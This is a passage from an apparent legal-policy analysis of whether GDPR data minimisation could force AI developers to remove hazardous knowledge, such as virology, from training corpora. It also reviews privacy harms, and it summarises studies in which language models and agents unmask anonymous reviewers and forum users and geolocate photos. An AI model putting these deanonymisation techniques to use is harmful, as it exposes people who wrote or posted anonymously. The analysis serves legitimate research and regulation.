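Ganesh and colleagues tried their version on records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. Keeping only 18.75% of the data reduced the model's accuracy by 2%, and keeping 6.25% reduced it by 5%. Most of the data was therefore unnecessary for that purpose, if a small loss of accuracy was acceptable.

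Shanmugam and colleagues propose a related rule for deciding when to stop collecting data. Performance usually improves slowly at first, then steadily, and finally hardly at all. An organisation should stop when

dQ/dn ≤ t

where Q is the model's performance, n is the amount of data collected so far, and t is the smallest improvement that would justify collecting more. They argue that an organisation would struggle to call further data necessary once performance has levelled off. They tested the approach on systems that recommend films and local businesses.

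This rule may have the opposite of its intended effect on hazardous knowledge. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to models' recall of scholarly references, in which going from 10 works on a topic to 100 counts for as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If other knowledge follows a similar pattern, an extra document matters most for rare subjects. Weapons-related biology is much rarer online than football, so a developer who wanted its model to know about both would have to stop adding documents about football first.

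### One filter judged by two purposes

Both formulas require a measure of performance, which stands in for the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues' results show how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose that a fall of up to one percentage point from their unfiltered model to the one trained with the strict filter is acceptable.

Under the first purpose, the developer wants a general assistant and does not measure biology. The earlier table gives an average for four general tests, but one of them, MMLU, includes some biology. Removing it from the unfiltered model's average gives

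(4 × 56.05 − 44.92) / 3 = 59.76

and the same calculation for the filtered model gives 59.64. Under the second purpose, the developer also wants the model to be useful to biologists. It therefore adds the biology test without the guessable questions, and gives all four tests equal weight.

| Purpose | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall | Were the removed documents necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, biology not measured | 59.76% | 59.64% | 0.12 points | No |
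| General assistant, biology included | 55.56% | 53.57% | 1.99 points | Yes |

The models and the filter are the same in both rows, but the verdict flips. Biology does not even need to count for a quarter of the total. If w is the weight of the biology test, then

fall = 0.12 × (1 − w) + 7.60 × w

where 7.60 points is the filtered model's loss on that test. The fall reaches one point when w is about 0.12, so a developer could justify the documents by giving biology an eighth of the weight.

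Whether the filter passes also depends on the margin, which Article 5(1)(c) does not set. With a margin of two points, the filter would just pass under both purposes. The general tests are noisy, so the true fall under the first purpose could be somewhat larger than 0.12 points.

A developer could honestly use this biology test to measure usefulness, even though it was designed as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. One of its topics is which viruses carry genes into cells efficiently, and researchers who develop gene therapies need to know that too. A developer could also write its own virology test, and the result would probably be similar as long as the test covered enough of the same material.

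### Every subject outside the tests

A supporter of the proposal would prefer the first purpose, but if a subject is unnecessary whenever its removal leaves the test scores unchanged, nearly every subject is unnecessary. The three remaining tests measure common sense and the ability to predict the last word of a passage. A developer could probably remove everything about medieval history, tax law, Estonian grammar or knitting from the corpus without affecting the scores.

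A developer's tests cover only a sample of what it wants the model to do, so leaving virology out of them does not show that the model doesn't need to know virology. The developer may have run out of time or money to test it.

Testing on the whole corpus does not solve the problem. Ganesh and colleagues measure error on the original dataset, so each subject counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a subject makes up one thousandth of the corpus, and removing it doubles the model's error on that subject. If all subjects started with equal error and the error on the others stays the same, the average error rises by only 0.1%. A small subject will therefore nearly always look unnecessary, whether it is nerve agents or a minority language, and judging a thousand such subjects one at a time could justify removing the entire corpus.

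An authority could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to state their purposes and choose their tests before training. A developer could then no longer add virology to its purposes after someone complained about the virology papers in its training data. It could still include virology from the start, however, and the developers of the most capable general-purpose models have strong reasons to do so. The third premise is most convincing for a model with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about bank accounts, but such a model would probably be the least dangerous kind even before any data was removed.

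### Replaceable text

The filtering experiments also test something slightly different from what the law requires. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, replacing whatever the filter removed with other text. The general scores stayed about the same because the replacement text worked equally well. This shows that the removed text was replaceable, but not that the models could have done as well with less text overall.

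Data minimisation concerns excess data. Replacing virology documents with celebrity gossip does not make a corpus smaller, and it probably adds personal data. Under the EDPB's question about less intrusive alternatives, a replacement containing less personal data would be preferable whether or not the original documents were hazardous.

To show that the virology papers were excessive, a developer would have to train a model with the papers removed and not replaced. It should also train another model after removing the same amount of text at random. If the two models did equally well on the general tests, the virology papers would be no more dispensable than any other text. None of the filtering studies described earlier reports this comparison.

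Ganesh and colleagues' results suggest that individual entries are often interchangeable. They ran one of their algorithms five times on the bank data, each time removing 75% of the entries, and the remaining datasets overlapped by at most 25.51%. If that figure is the share of one dataset that also appears in another, it is almost exactly what random selection would produce. Very few individual entries were necessary, even though the model needed some data.

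When many selections of data would satisfy the minimisation rule, a developer needs another reason to choose between them. Ganesh and colleagues added a privacy score so that their algorithms removed the most revealing information first. On a set of handwritten digits, this cut the risk of re-identifying a record by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. A developer could use a hazard score in the same way to remove the most dangerous documents first. The mathematics would work equally well, but the minimisation rule exists to protect privacy, so an authority that wanted to impose a hazard score would need to show that data protection law allows it to consider danger to the public.

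## What a European data protection authority may weigh and order

The fourth premise is that a supervisory authority may treat danger to the public as a reason to act, and may then order the dangerous text removed. The GDPR's wording gives some support to the first claim, but a removal order is harder to justify because the power to require deletion applies to personal data.

### Whose interests enter the balance

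Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, and developers who scrape the web usually rely on legitimate interest. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB divides the test for this basis into three steps, and a developer must pass all of them:

1. The developer or a third party pursues a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative.
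2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of data subjects do not override it.

Danger would most naturally count in the third step, called the balancing test. Under Article 6(1)(f), however, the interests of the developer and third parties count in favour of processing, while only those of data subjects count against it. A hospital's interest in a model trained on virology can therefore support training, even if nobody at the hospital appears in the corpus. The interests of a person whom an attacker might infect don't count against training unless that person is also a data subject.

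Supporters of the proposal could answer that almost everyone is a data subject of a corpus scraped from the web. A weapon would probably hurt many people whose names, posts or photographs are in the training data. The EDPB also interprets data subjects' interests broadly in its Opinion. Besides privacy, it mentions mental health, access to work, discrimination, and the risk that people will censor themselves because they feel watched. It adds that a deployed model may endanger "the security and safety of the individual", for instance when someone uses it with malicious intent. An authority may consider whether the developer has taken measures against misuse.

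Nothing else in the Opinion comes as close to the fourth premise. However, its examples of misuse are deepfakes, disinformation, phishing and other fraud, and manipulative chatbots. The controls it describes limit what people can do with a finished model, and it does not suggest removing the underlying knowledge from the training data.

Article 6(1)(f) also covers only those interests of data subjects "which require protection of personal data". People have an overwhelming interest in not being poisoned by a nerve agent, but deleting their names from a corpus would do nothing to prevent it. If an authority did count everyone's safety, it would have to count everyone's benefits too, since the EDPB allows benefits to data subjects to weigh in the developer's favour. The authority would then be comparing the risk of a pandemic with the value of better vaccines, and it is far from obvious which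 would weigh more.

A developer who seemed likely to fail the balancing test could still add safeguards to shift the balance in its favour. Among other safeguards, the EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training data with fake ones. It considers this particularly suitable where the content of the personal data does not matter to the processing, and gives language-model training as an example. Making these replacements in a virology paper would leave its method intact. The EDPB also suggests excluding websites that are "particularly intrusive due to the sensitivity of their subject matter". This permits exclusion by subject, but the reason is intrusion into people's lives, which does not apply to a page about culturing viruses.

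### Risks to "natural persons"

Four other articles of the GDPR use wider wording than the balancing test. They all refer to risks to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", which means any human being. Article 24 requires controllers to take suitable measures to comply with the regulation and to be able to prove compliance. Article 25 requires them to build data protection principles, including minimisation, into the design of their processing. Article 32 deals with the security of personal data, and Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to be high-risk.

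Article 25 requires the controller to take account of risks to "natural persons" and to protect the rights of "data subjects". The drafters seem to have chosen the two terms deliberately, since they would have had little reason to switch within one sentence if the groups were identical. Under Recital 75, in the regulation's preamble, the relevant damage can be physical.

It also makes sense to protect some people who are not in the data. Suppose a leaked database reveals where a witness lives, and a criminal sets fire to the house. The witness's flatmate may not appear in the database, but it would be strange if the organisation that held the data could ignore the danger to the flatmate.

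The fourth premise rests on Article 25, which ties the strictness of a controller's measures to the risk. Those measures must put minimisation, among other principles, into effect. The victims of a biological weapon are natural persons, and their injuries are physical damage. A developer whose corpus could help someone make such a weapon should therefore minimise it more strictly than one whose corpus could not.

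Article 35 gives mixed evidence on whether outsiders count. An impact assessment must cover the risks to "data subjects", but when the controller chooses measures against those risks, it must consider the rights and legitimate interests of data subjects "and other persons concerned". The drafters either wanted outsiders to matter only at some stages or did not use the terms very carefully.

### Whether the danger comes from personal data

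Even if anyone can be a victim, the GDPR covers only risks caused by processing personal data. Recital 75 refers to risks that "may result from personal data processing", and Article 25 refers to risks "posed by the processing". The regulation defines processing as something done to personal data.

One way to apply this limit is to ask whether removing the personal data would also remove the danger. It would in the witness example, because the criminal needed the address, but the virology paper would still contain the method. The GDPR therefore protects the flatmate, but probably not the victims of the weapon.

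A data protection authority is not responsible for every risk created by an operation that processes personal data. A chemical plant may use staff records to decide who works which shift, but nobody thinks the authority is responsible for preventing explosions there. A supporter might argue that training on a mixed corpus is a single operation, so every risk it creates is a risk posed by the processing, but that reasoning would also make the authority responsible for preventing the plant's explosions.

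The other possible reply uses the wider reading of "personal data", under which an entire signed paper is personal data about its author. Training on the method would then be processing personal data, and deleting that data would remove the danger. The logic is sound, but it makes the fourth premise depend on the most doubtful version of the second. It would also protect the public from a signed protocol but not from an unsigned copy of it whose author nobody could trace.

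Articles 24 and 25 are also limited because they require only measures to comply with the GDPR. A higher risk therefore calls for more careful compliance but adds no new obligations. A developer with a dangerous corpus might have to search more thoroughly for unnecessary telephone numbers, but this would not make anyone safer from a virus. Article 32 covers risks such as the theft or loss of personal data and has little to do with which subjects a model learns.

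Article 35 may be the most useful of the four in practice. If "natural persons" includes possible victims of a weapon, a developer might have to describe the danger to them in its impact assessment. If a high risk remained despite the developer's safeguards, Article 36 would then require it to consult the authority before training. Neither article requires the developer to delete anything.

### Authorities without weapons expertise

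Even if a court accepted that danger to strangers counts, someone would still have to judge how dangerous each kind of text is. Data protection authorities employ lawyers and technologists, but deciding whether a paper on viral transmission would help an attacker more than a vaccine developer requires virologists, and perhaps secret intelligence about what attackers already know.

A more basic objection is that the authority would be using its power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. Courts in many European countries can annul a decision on that ground. The EDPB recalls that, under Article 51, authorities monitor how the GDPR is applied in order to protect people's rights "in relation to processing". Article 23 mentions public security, but as a reason for member states to restrict people's data protection rights. If legislators had also wanted authorities to delete data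 for public security, they could have said so.

Data protection authorities already deal with matters outside their speciality and can ask for help. The EDPB expects them to consider children's mental health, for example, though nobody expects their staff to be experts in it. An authority could ask a biosecurity agency which documents matter, as long as it made the final decision itself, because Article 52 of the GDPR forbids it to take instructions from anyone.

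A 2023 CJEU judgment in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority gives this reply some support. The Court held that a competition authority may examine whether a company has breached the GDPR if it needs to do so to decide whether the company has abused a dominant position. The competition authority must first consult the data protection authorities. By analogy, a data protection authority could consider a biosecurity agency's findings when its own decision required them.

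But the German authority was still enforcing competition law. A data protection authority would also need a breach of data protection law before it could act on the danger, which suggests a smaller role for danger than the fourth premise gives it. No authority can investigate every corpus, so it could reasonably start with developers whose surplus personal data sit among weapons-related text, and it might treat their breaches as more serious. When an authority chooses a measure, the EDPB suggests that it consider how serious the breach is, how much personal data it involves, what risks data subjects face, and whether the measure is technically possible and affordable. Authorities may consider other factors too. The order would still have to fit the breach, and deleting or anonymising the personal data would normally be enough to cure it.

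### What an authority can order

Article 58(2) gives authorities ten corrective powers. Four concern individual requests, data breaches, certificates and transfers of data outside the EU, and would be of little use here. The table sets out the other six, followed by the two most drastic measures the EDPB discusses in its Opinion.

| Measure | Effect on personal data | Effect on a bare viral genome in the corpus |
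|---|---|---|
| Warning | The developer learns that its plans would probably break the law | None |
| Reprimand | The authority puts a past breach on record | None |
| Order to comply | The developer must change its practice, if necessary in a specified way and by a deadline | None, unless the developer chooses to delete whole documents |
| Temporary limit or ban | The developer must stop using the data | Delay, if the developer cannot separate the genome from the personal data |
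| Order to erase personal data | The developer deletes the data | None |
| Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The developer has an incentive to collect less | None directly |
| Erasure of the whole dataset | All personal data are deleted | The genome is deleted, but the developer can download it again |
| Erasure of the model | Any personal data stored in the parameters are deleted | The model's knowledge is lost until the developer trains another |

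According to the EDPB, an authority that finds personal data were processed unlawfully may order the developer to erase the affected part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, where this is proportionate. It may also consider less destructive remedies, such as retraining the model.

This order of preference is poorly suited to removing hazardous knowledge. Partial erasure, the most proportionate measure, leaves the genome and the method in place. The measures that would remove them also remove everything else, and they are available only when partial erasure is not possible. A developer that lost its whole corpus could lawfully rebuild it from anonymised text, including the virology. If the developer had already published the model's weights, deleting its own copy would not affect copies that others had downloaded.

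An authority that wanted to be more selective might use an order to comply under Article 58(2)(d), which lets it specify how the developer must do so. It could find that a set of virology papers contained unnecessary personal data and direct the developer to delete the papers rather than anonymise them. This power comes closest to what the proposal needs. But the developer would appeal, arguing that anonymisation is a less burdensome way to end the breach, and a court applying the usual proportionality test would probably agree. The authority would really be insisting on deletion because the method described in the papers is dangerous, so the case would again depend on whether it may use its powers for that purpose.

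The EDPB also limits the Opinion's passage on deletion to developers who had no legal basis for their processing. A developer with too much data may well fall into this category, because processing that fails the necessity test cannot rely on legitimate interest. But the Opinion does not cover what should happen to a model whose developer had a valid basis and kept more data than it needed.

Unlawful training on personal data does not always affect the finished model. If the developer can show that the model's operation involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation and that the earlier breach should not affect it. Such a model could therefore stay in service even if it retained hazardous protocols.

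### Two cases against AI developers

Authorities have acted against several AI developers. In one early case, on March 30, 2023, the Garante, the Italian supervisory authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly on the ground that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante then listed its conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after publishing more information about its training, adding a form for people to object to the use of their data, and introducing an age check. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI challenged in court.

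The other case concerned the social network X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to intervene. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and the case ended on September 4 when X made this commitment permanent. On the same day the Irish authority asked the EDPB for what became Opinion 28/2024.

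The Italian dispute was about what people knew and whether they could object, and the Irish one was about whose posts X had used and when. Neither authority asked for a topic to be removed from the training data. The Italian case shows that an authority can get quick results from a large developer, since OpenAI made its changes within a month. That speed would be valuable in an emergency if the authority had a lawful reason to act.

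### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is also revising parts of the GDPR. The Commission's text for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, dates from November 19, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It can become law only if the Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, agree on it. The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a way to streamline data, privacy and cyber reporting rules.

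The position keeps the existing definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission had wanted to narrow it and that member states had opposed the change since February. However, they added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace people's names. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. This largely follows the CJEU's reasoning in the Banco Popular case. A developer who bought a coded dataset might have no minimisation duty for it, so the second premise would cover slightly less text than before.

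The Commission proposed a new Article 88c that would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and balancing, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The member states rejected it in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the rejection as final. By June 22 the idea had returned in a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), and the October position includes it as Article 88bis.

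People disagree about how much this would change. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group led by Maximilian Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argues that AI processing would automatically become lawful. Cornelißen points out that developers already rely on legitimate interest and that the balancing test remains, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). The June wording supports Cornelißen, since it provides that AI development "may be regarded" as serving a legitimate interest "where appropriate", except where data subjects' interests override it. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, welcomes the Commission's version for removing legal uncertainty that had held back European developers.

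The Commission's proposal named data minimisation among the safeguards that developers would have to show. SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*, a software company's summary, specifies minimisation when selecting sources as well as during training and testing, but lists this under the exception for sensitive data. A duty to minimise when choosing sources would at least have applied at the same stage as a pretraining filter for hazardous knowledge.

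That duty seems to have disappeared. The June recital on legitimate interest calls for suitable safeguards, but its only example is preventing the disclosure of personal data that remain in a model. According to noyb, the October article refers to the right to object and to Article 24, which both apply anyway, and adds no material safeguards. The loss may be mostly symbolic. The June recital does not affect the GDPR's other provisions, so Article 5(1)(c) would still apply to the choice of sources. The Commission's version also concerned the minimisation of personal data, so a developer could have complied with it without removing any laboratory methods.

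The member states were more specific about sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Under the June draft, a developer may have such data in its corpus only incidentally, and must take measures to avoid it, "such as the filtering out" of these categories during collection. The developer must remove any sensitive data it still finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer must instead keep the data from being disclosed or used in outputs. Cornelißen describes much the same rule in the October position.

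This rule comes close to a legally required pretraining filter, but hazardous knowledge is not one of the categories it covers. It would affect some virology papers, because a report on an identifiable patient contains health data. Removing the patient's details would be enough to comply.

One of the Commission's recitals, which the June document reproduces alongside the member states' changes, would have brought danger into the balancing test indirectly. It calls for controllers to consider whether their interest benefits "the data subject and society at large". A supporter could argue that if benefits to society count in a developer's favour, dangers to society should count against it. But the recital gives only examples of benefits, such as detecting bias and making services more accessible, and a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

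The Parliament has not yet settled its position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' text, and expects the Parliament's position in February 2027. That would miss the deadline EU leaders set in March, when they called for agreement before the end of 2026. Negotiators could still restore the duty to minimise when selecting sources, but to cover a viral genome they would have to extend it beyond personal data, making it a different kind of law.

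## Hazards that consist of personal data

Some dangerous material is information about people, so data protection law already applies to it and the second premise holds. A home address can help an attacker find a witness, and a recording of someone's voice can help a fraudster imitate them. Much of the fourth premise holds too, since the person in danger is usually a data subject whose interests an authority must consider.

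The remaining premises are the first, that removing the data makes the model less dangerous, and the third, that the developer does not need the data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish several ways in which a model can expose someone. It can repeat what it memorised in training, infer new facts from material a user provides, or gather scattered facts from the web. Removing a person's data from the pretraining corpus prevents the model from memorising that data, but does much less to stop it from inferring facts about the person or gathering them from the web.

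### Locating and profiling people

A model can reveal someone's telephone number because the number was in its training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger and better-trained models tend to memorise and repeat more such information. Mireshghallah and Li still consider the threat overrated for pretraining, because models rarely reproduce text they have seen only a few times. They worry more about later stages of training, where developers train repeatedly on smaller datasets.

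Filtering works well against memorised contact details, because a model cannot infer a telephone number from general knowledge. But Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) that removing some people's details can cause a model to memorise other people's. A developer that deletes data only when someone complains could therefore expose people who never complained. Filtering out all telephone numbers should largely avoid this.

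Photographs are harder to deal with. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* that models could locate 61% of images resembling social media posts, though they did poorly on generic street views. Models can do this without explicit training for the task (*GeoShield*, 2025). They probably learn it from ordinary pictures of buildings, road signs and landscapes, most of which are not personal data. Even if a developer deleted every photograph of a particular woman, the model might still work out where she took her next one. Removing the skill would mean removing much of what the model knows about places.

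Search tools create a similar problem. In one of Mireshghallah and Li's examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. The name matters because people use pets' names to recover passwords. It was on the web, so keeping it out of the training data would not have helped. Of the 1,322 privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li reviewed, only 0.2% dealt with this kind of search, while 48.4% dealt with models repeating their training data.

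### Unmasking anonymous writers

Models can also identify people from their writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers and had to recognise the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere.

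The researchers also asked the model to rate how familiar each reviewer was. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated completely unfamiliar, but 76% of those by people it rated very familiar. A smaller test used 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and varied how long the model reasoned before answering.

| Model's familiarity with the account | Correct with low reasoning effort | Correct with maximum effort |
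|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

These results suggest that a model would be worse at recognising someone if their writing were removed from the corpus, but could still recognise everyone else. However, familiarity is a stand-in for how much of a person's writing was in the training data, and Desai and colleagues did not train a model with anyone's writing removed. The large gains from reasoning in the second row suggest that a filter that left a few traces of someone might not protect them for long.

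A language model can identify a writer from subject matter as well as style. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the title and abstract of each of 34 recent research papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. In 53% of cases, at least one of the two was an author of the paper. With the full text, the model named an author in 76% of cases. Much of its ability to identify authors therefore seems to come from its knowledge of who works on what, which also helps people find experts.

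A model with web access needs to remember much less to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the details that directly identified them, and asked an AI agent to identify them. The agent identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. These users were probably easier to find than most, since they had not tried to hide.

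Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation alone cannot explain their results, because their methods worked much better when the models reasoned for longer. Filtering the training corpus would do little against an agent that reads anonymous posts in its prompt and finds the author's public profile online. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a biology abstract that someone gave them.

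Lermen and colleagues think models mainly make such investigations cheaper, since a skilled human could spot the same clues. In some settings, models also seem to be better than humans at identifying people. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models named the right author of a scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers under the same conditions.

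### Military surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that personal data in commercial models are a national security risk. They say the debate about dangerous AI has focused on "hypothetical" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and overlooked surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces already use AI.

The argument starts from the claim that training data make an AI system distinctive, since its hardware and software are fairly ordinary. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal data, which are also valuable intelligence. An adversary could extract those data from a model, or use the model to infer things about the people in them. Limits on computing power or on publishing weights would not prevent this. Khlaaf and her co-authors therefore urge policymakers to consider removing personal data from the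 training data of general-purpose models. They also suggest extending data minimisation to restrict collecting personal data, and transferring them to third parties, for intelligence purposes.

This comes closer to the proposal than most writing on minimisation, because it treats the removal of training data as a security measure, but the evidence for that remedy is weak. The main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli military systems that relied on personal data and, according to Khlaaf and colleagues, facilitated a heavy civilian death toll in Gaza. As they acknowledge, none is a general-purpose model. An army that has its own files on a population has little need for personal data memorised by a commercial model.

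Khlaaf and colleagues' other examples have the same weakness. A defence contractor advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources fed into it. Someone else connected smart glasses to a face recognition service that found web pages about strangers, and a language model then picked out the strangers' names and jobs from those pages. In both cases the model received the personal data when someone used it, so removing those data from its training corpus would have made little difference. Restricting the sale of personal data, which they also recommend, would probably do more.

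Mireshghallah and Li's view that models seldom reproduce pretraining data word for word also weakens the argument about extraction. But Desai and colleagues' results show that a model can hold a lot of information about someone without reproducing any text. People who write a lot online are the most exposed, so a dissident blogger is at greater risk than a neighbour who never posts.

Developers can filter both data that helps with surveillance and data that helps with weapons. Weapons remain a concern because AI's abilities in biology have grown considerably since 2024. But Khlaaf and colleagues point out that surveillance systems already harm people, which is a good reason not to treat weapons as the only hazard.

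They also stress that these systems make mistakes, and mistakes multiply when the person sought is rare. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of a system's identifications that are correct:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have a true match among the candidates. T is the share of those people whom the system identifies correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of people with no true match whom the system matches to someone.

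Using Reddit histories, they estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, a system could find at least 9% of the matches with 90% precision. But they tested only 5,000 people who had no match. A single false match among them would make F equal to 0.0002, and precision would fall to

0.000009 ÷ (0.000009 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. To reach 90%, F would have to be about one in a million, and a test on 5,000 people cannot show that. An army that relied on such a system to search a whole population could therefore be wrong about most of the people it picked out.

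### Cloned voices and faces

*Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, opens with a fraudster who clones someone's voice from an old YouTube video and uses the clone to empty the victim's bank account. A developer might have included the video among the many recordings that taught the model how human voices sound, or the fraudster might have given it to the finished model as a sample to copy. Modern cloning tools can imitate a speaker from a short sample even if the training data did not include that speaker, so removing the victim's video from the training set would not help while the fraudster could still download it.

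In an example from the EDPB's draft on scraping, an organisation that collects public recordings to build a voice generator, without measures to protect the data or limit malicious reuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. This supports the fourth premise, because the risk of misuse affects whether the training is lawful. But the developer could respond by adding safeguards or by paying actors to record their voices, and a model trained only on consenting actors might imitate a stranger just as well.

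Imitating someone's writing depends more on training data. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then asked the same model who had written each comment. The model recognised the intended user in 74 of 166 cases when it knew the account well and could identify it from real comments, and in none of 149 cases when it neither knew the account nor could identify it. Removing a user's comments from the training data should therefore make imitation from memory harder, although an impersonator could still paste some into the prompt. The test does not show whether the imitations would fool a human reader.

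Regulators became urgently concerned about the use of people's faces after image generators on social media made it easy to produce intimate pictures of real people. On February 23, 2026, 61 data protection and privacy authorities, including the EDPB, issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. They called for safeguards against misuse, openness about what the systems can do, fast removal of harmful content on request, and extra protection for children. They did not mention data minimisation or ask developers to remove anything from training data.

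The statement shows that authorities are willing to act on serious harm to people shown in AI-generated images. It gives less support to action on biological weapons, because the harm it describes comes from the misuse of the victim's likeness. The EDPB cites it in the draft on scraping, alongside the rule that scraping must have a lawful purpose.

Data minimisation could still help prevent fake intimate images. A model that turns an ordinary photograph into a nude one needs the victim's picture, which the user supplies, and knowledge of what naked bodies look like. It learns this from pictures of other people, which are personal data if those people are identifiable. The law can therefore apply to the pictures from which the model learns the dangerous skill, but not to a laboratory method that identifies no one. A developer whose terms forbid sexual images would also struggle to argue that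 it needs pictures of naked people, apart from some medical images and art. Removing such pictures would probably weaken the capability, though anyone who can download the model could try to restore it with further training.

### Human genetic data

Unlike a viral sequence, a person's genome is usually personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR lists genetic data among the special categories, which a controller may process only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent. The EDPB's draft offers some leeway for sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally, but that leeway does not cover a developer who deliberately trains on human genomes.

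Someone could misuse genetic data to identify a person from a trace of DNA, or to learn about a disease risk that the person wants to keep private. To identify the person, they would compare the trace with stored profiles, sometimes those of relatives. This requires a database rather than a trained model, so removing genomes from a training corpus would not prevent it.

Predicting disease is different, because a model can learn from many genomes which variants tend to accompany an illness. One person's genome barely affects that pattern. If the developer removed it, the model could no longer reproduce any of it from memory, but someone who obtained the genome elsewhere could still enter it and ask for a prediction. Removing all individual genomes would probably weaken the predictions, for doctors as well as blackmailers. None of the filtering experiments described earlier removed human genomes,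 so the size of either effect is unknown.

A developer might be able to replace individual genomes with less sensitive training data, such as a reference genome, which combines DNA from several people, and statistics about how common each variant is. If that worked nearly as well, individual genomes would be hard to call necessary. Removing them would protect the people they came from. But the model would keep most of its ability to predict disease, so a blackmailer could still use it on a stolen genome.

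### Whether developers need the data

The third premise is easiest to defend for the contact details of private individuals, because a general assistant has little need for a particular nurse's home address. Besides the filters for such details described earlier, the EDPB's draft on scraping lists measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test. One is to exclude content from publications that might expose people to abuse, prejudice or "even physical harm". This filter is based on danger, but the developer may choose other measures instead.

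Information about public figures is much easier to justify, since a useful assistant needs to know facts such as who governs France. Information about active forum users falls somewhere in between. Their comments may help teach a model to write or program, but the model rarely needs their usernames. Replacing usernames with placeholders would reduce the hazard more here than in a virology paper, because the posts endanger their author by linking a name to a writing style, and placeholders remove that link.

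Replacing names with placeholders would not remove every clue to a person's identity. Desai and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time when public peer reviews cited the reviewer's own work, and 17% of the time for other reviews. A developer would also want to keep some names, so that its model could identify who wrote a famous novel.

The third premise is much weaker for general skills such as working out where a photograph was taken, inferring things about a writer from their text or copying a voice. A developer may not need any particular person's data to teach these skills, but it needs data from somebody. Minimisation might change whose data it uses, or lead it to use synthetic data, without making the model any less capable. Some of these skills are also what the developer is selling, as with a voice generator, and the rest are hard to separate from general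 ability.

King and Saade call privacy frameworks such as the GDPR "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build these models, and want policymakers to reduce or remove personal data before training. Their claim seems too strong as a description of current European law, since the EDPB accepts training on large volumes of data and the Cologne court allowed Meta's training to go ahead. But it is reasonable for untargeted scraping, which collects personal data before anyone has considered its purpose.

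King and Saade also recognise that a model may still predict the missing information from other sources, and that the only certain way to remove data from a finished model is to retrain it without them. They suggest blocking certain outputs as a further safeguard. This is fairly simple for social security numbers but much harder for a subject such as mental health, where a filter could easily block too much. Filtering also requires the developer to keep the information it wants to block, so the developer may end up holding more personal data than if it relied on removal alone.

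## Data minimisation in United States law

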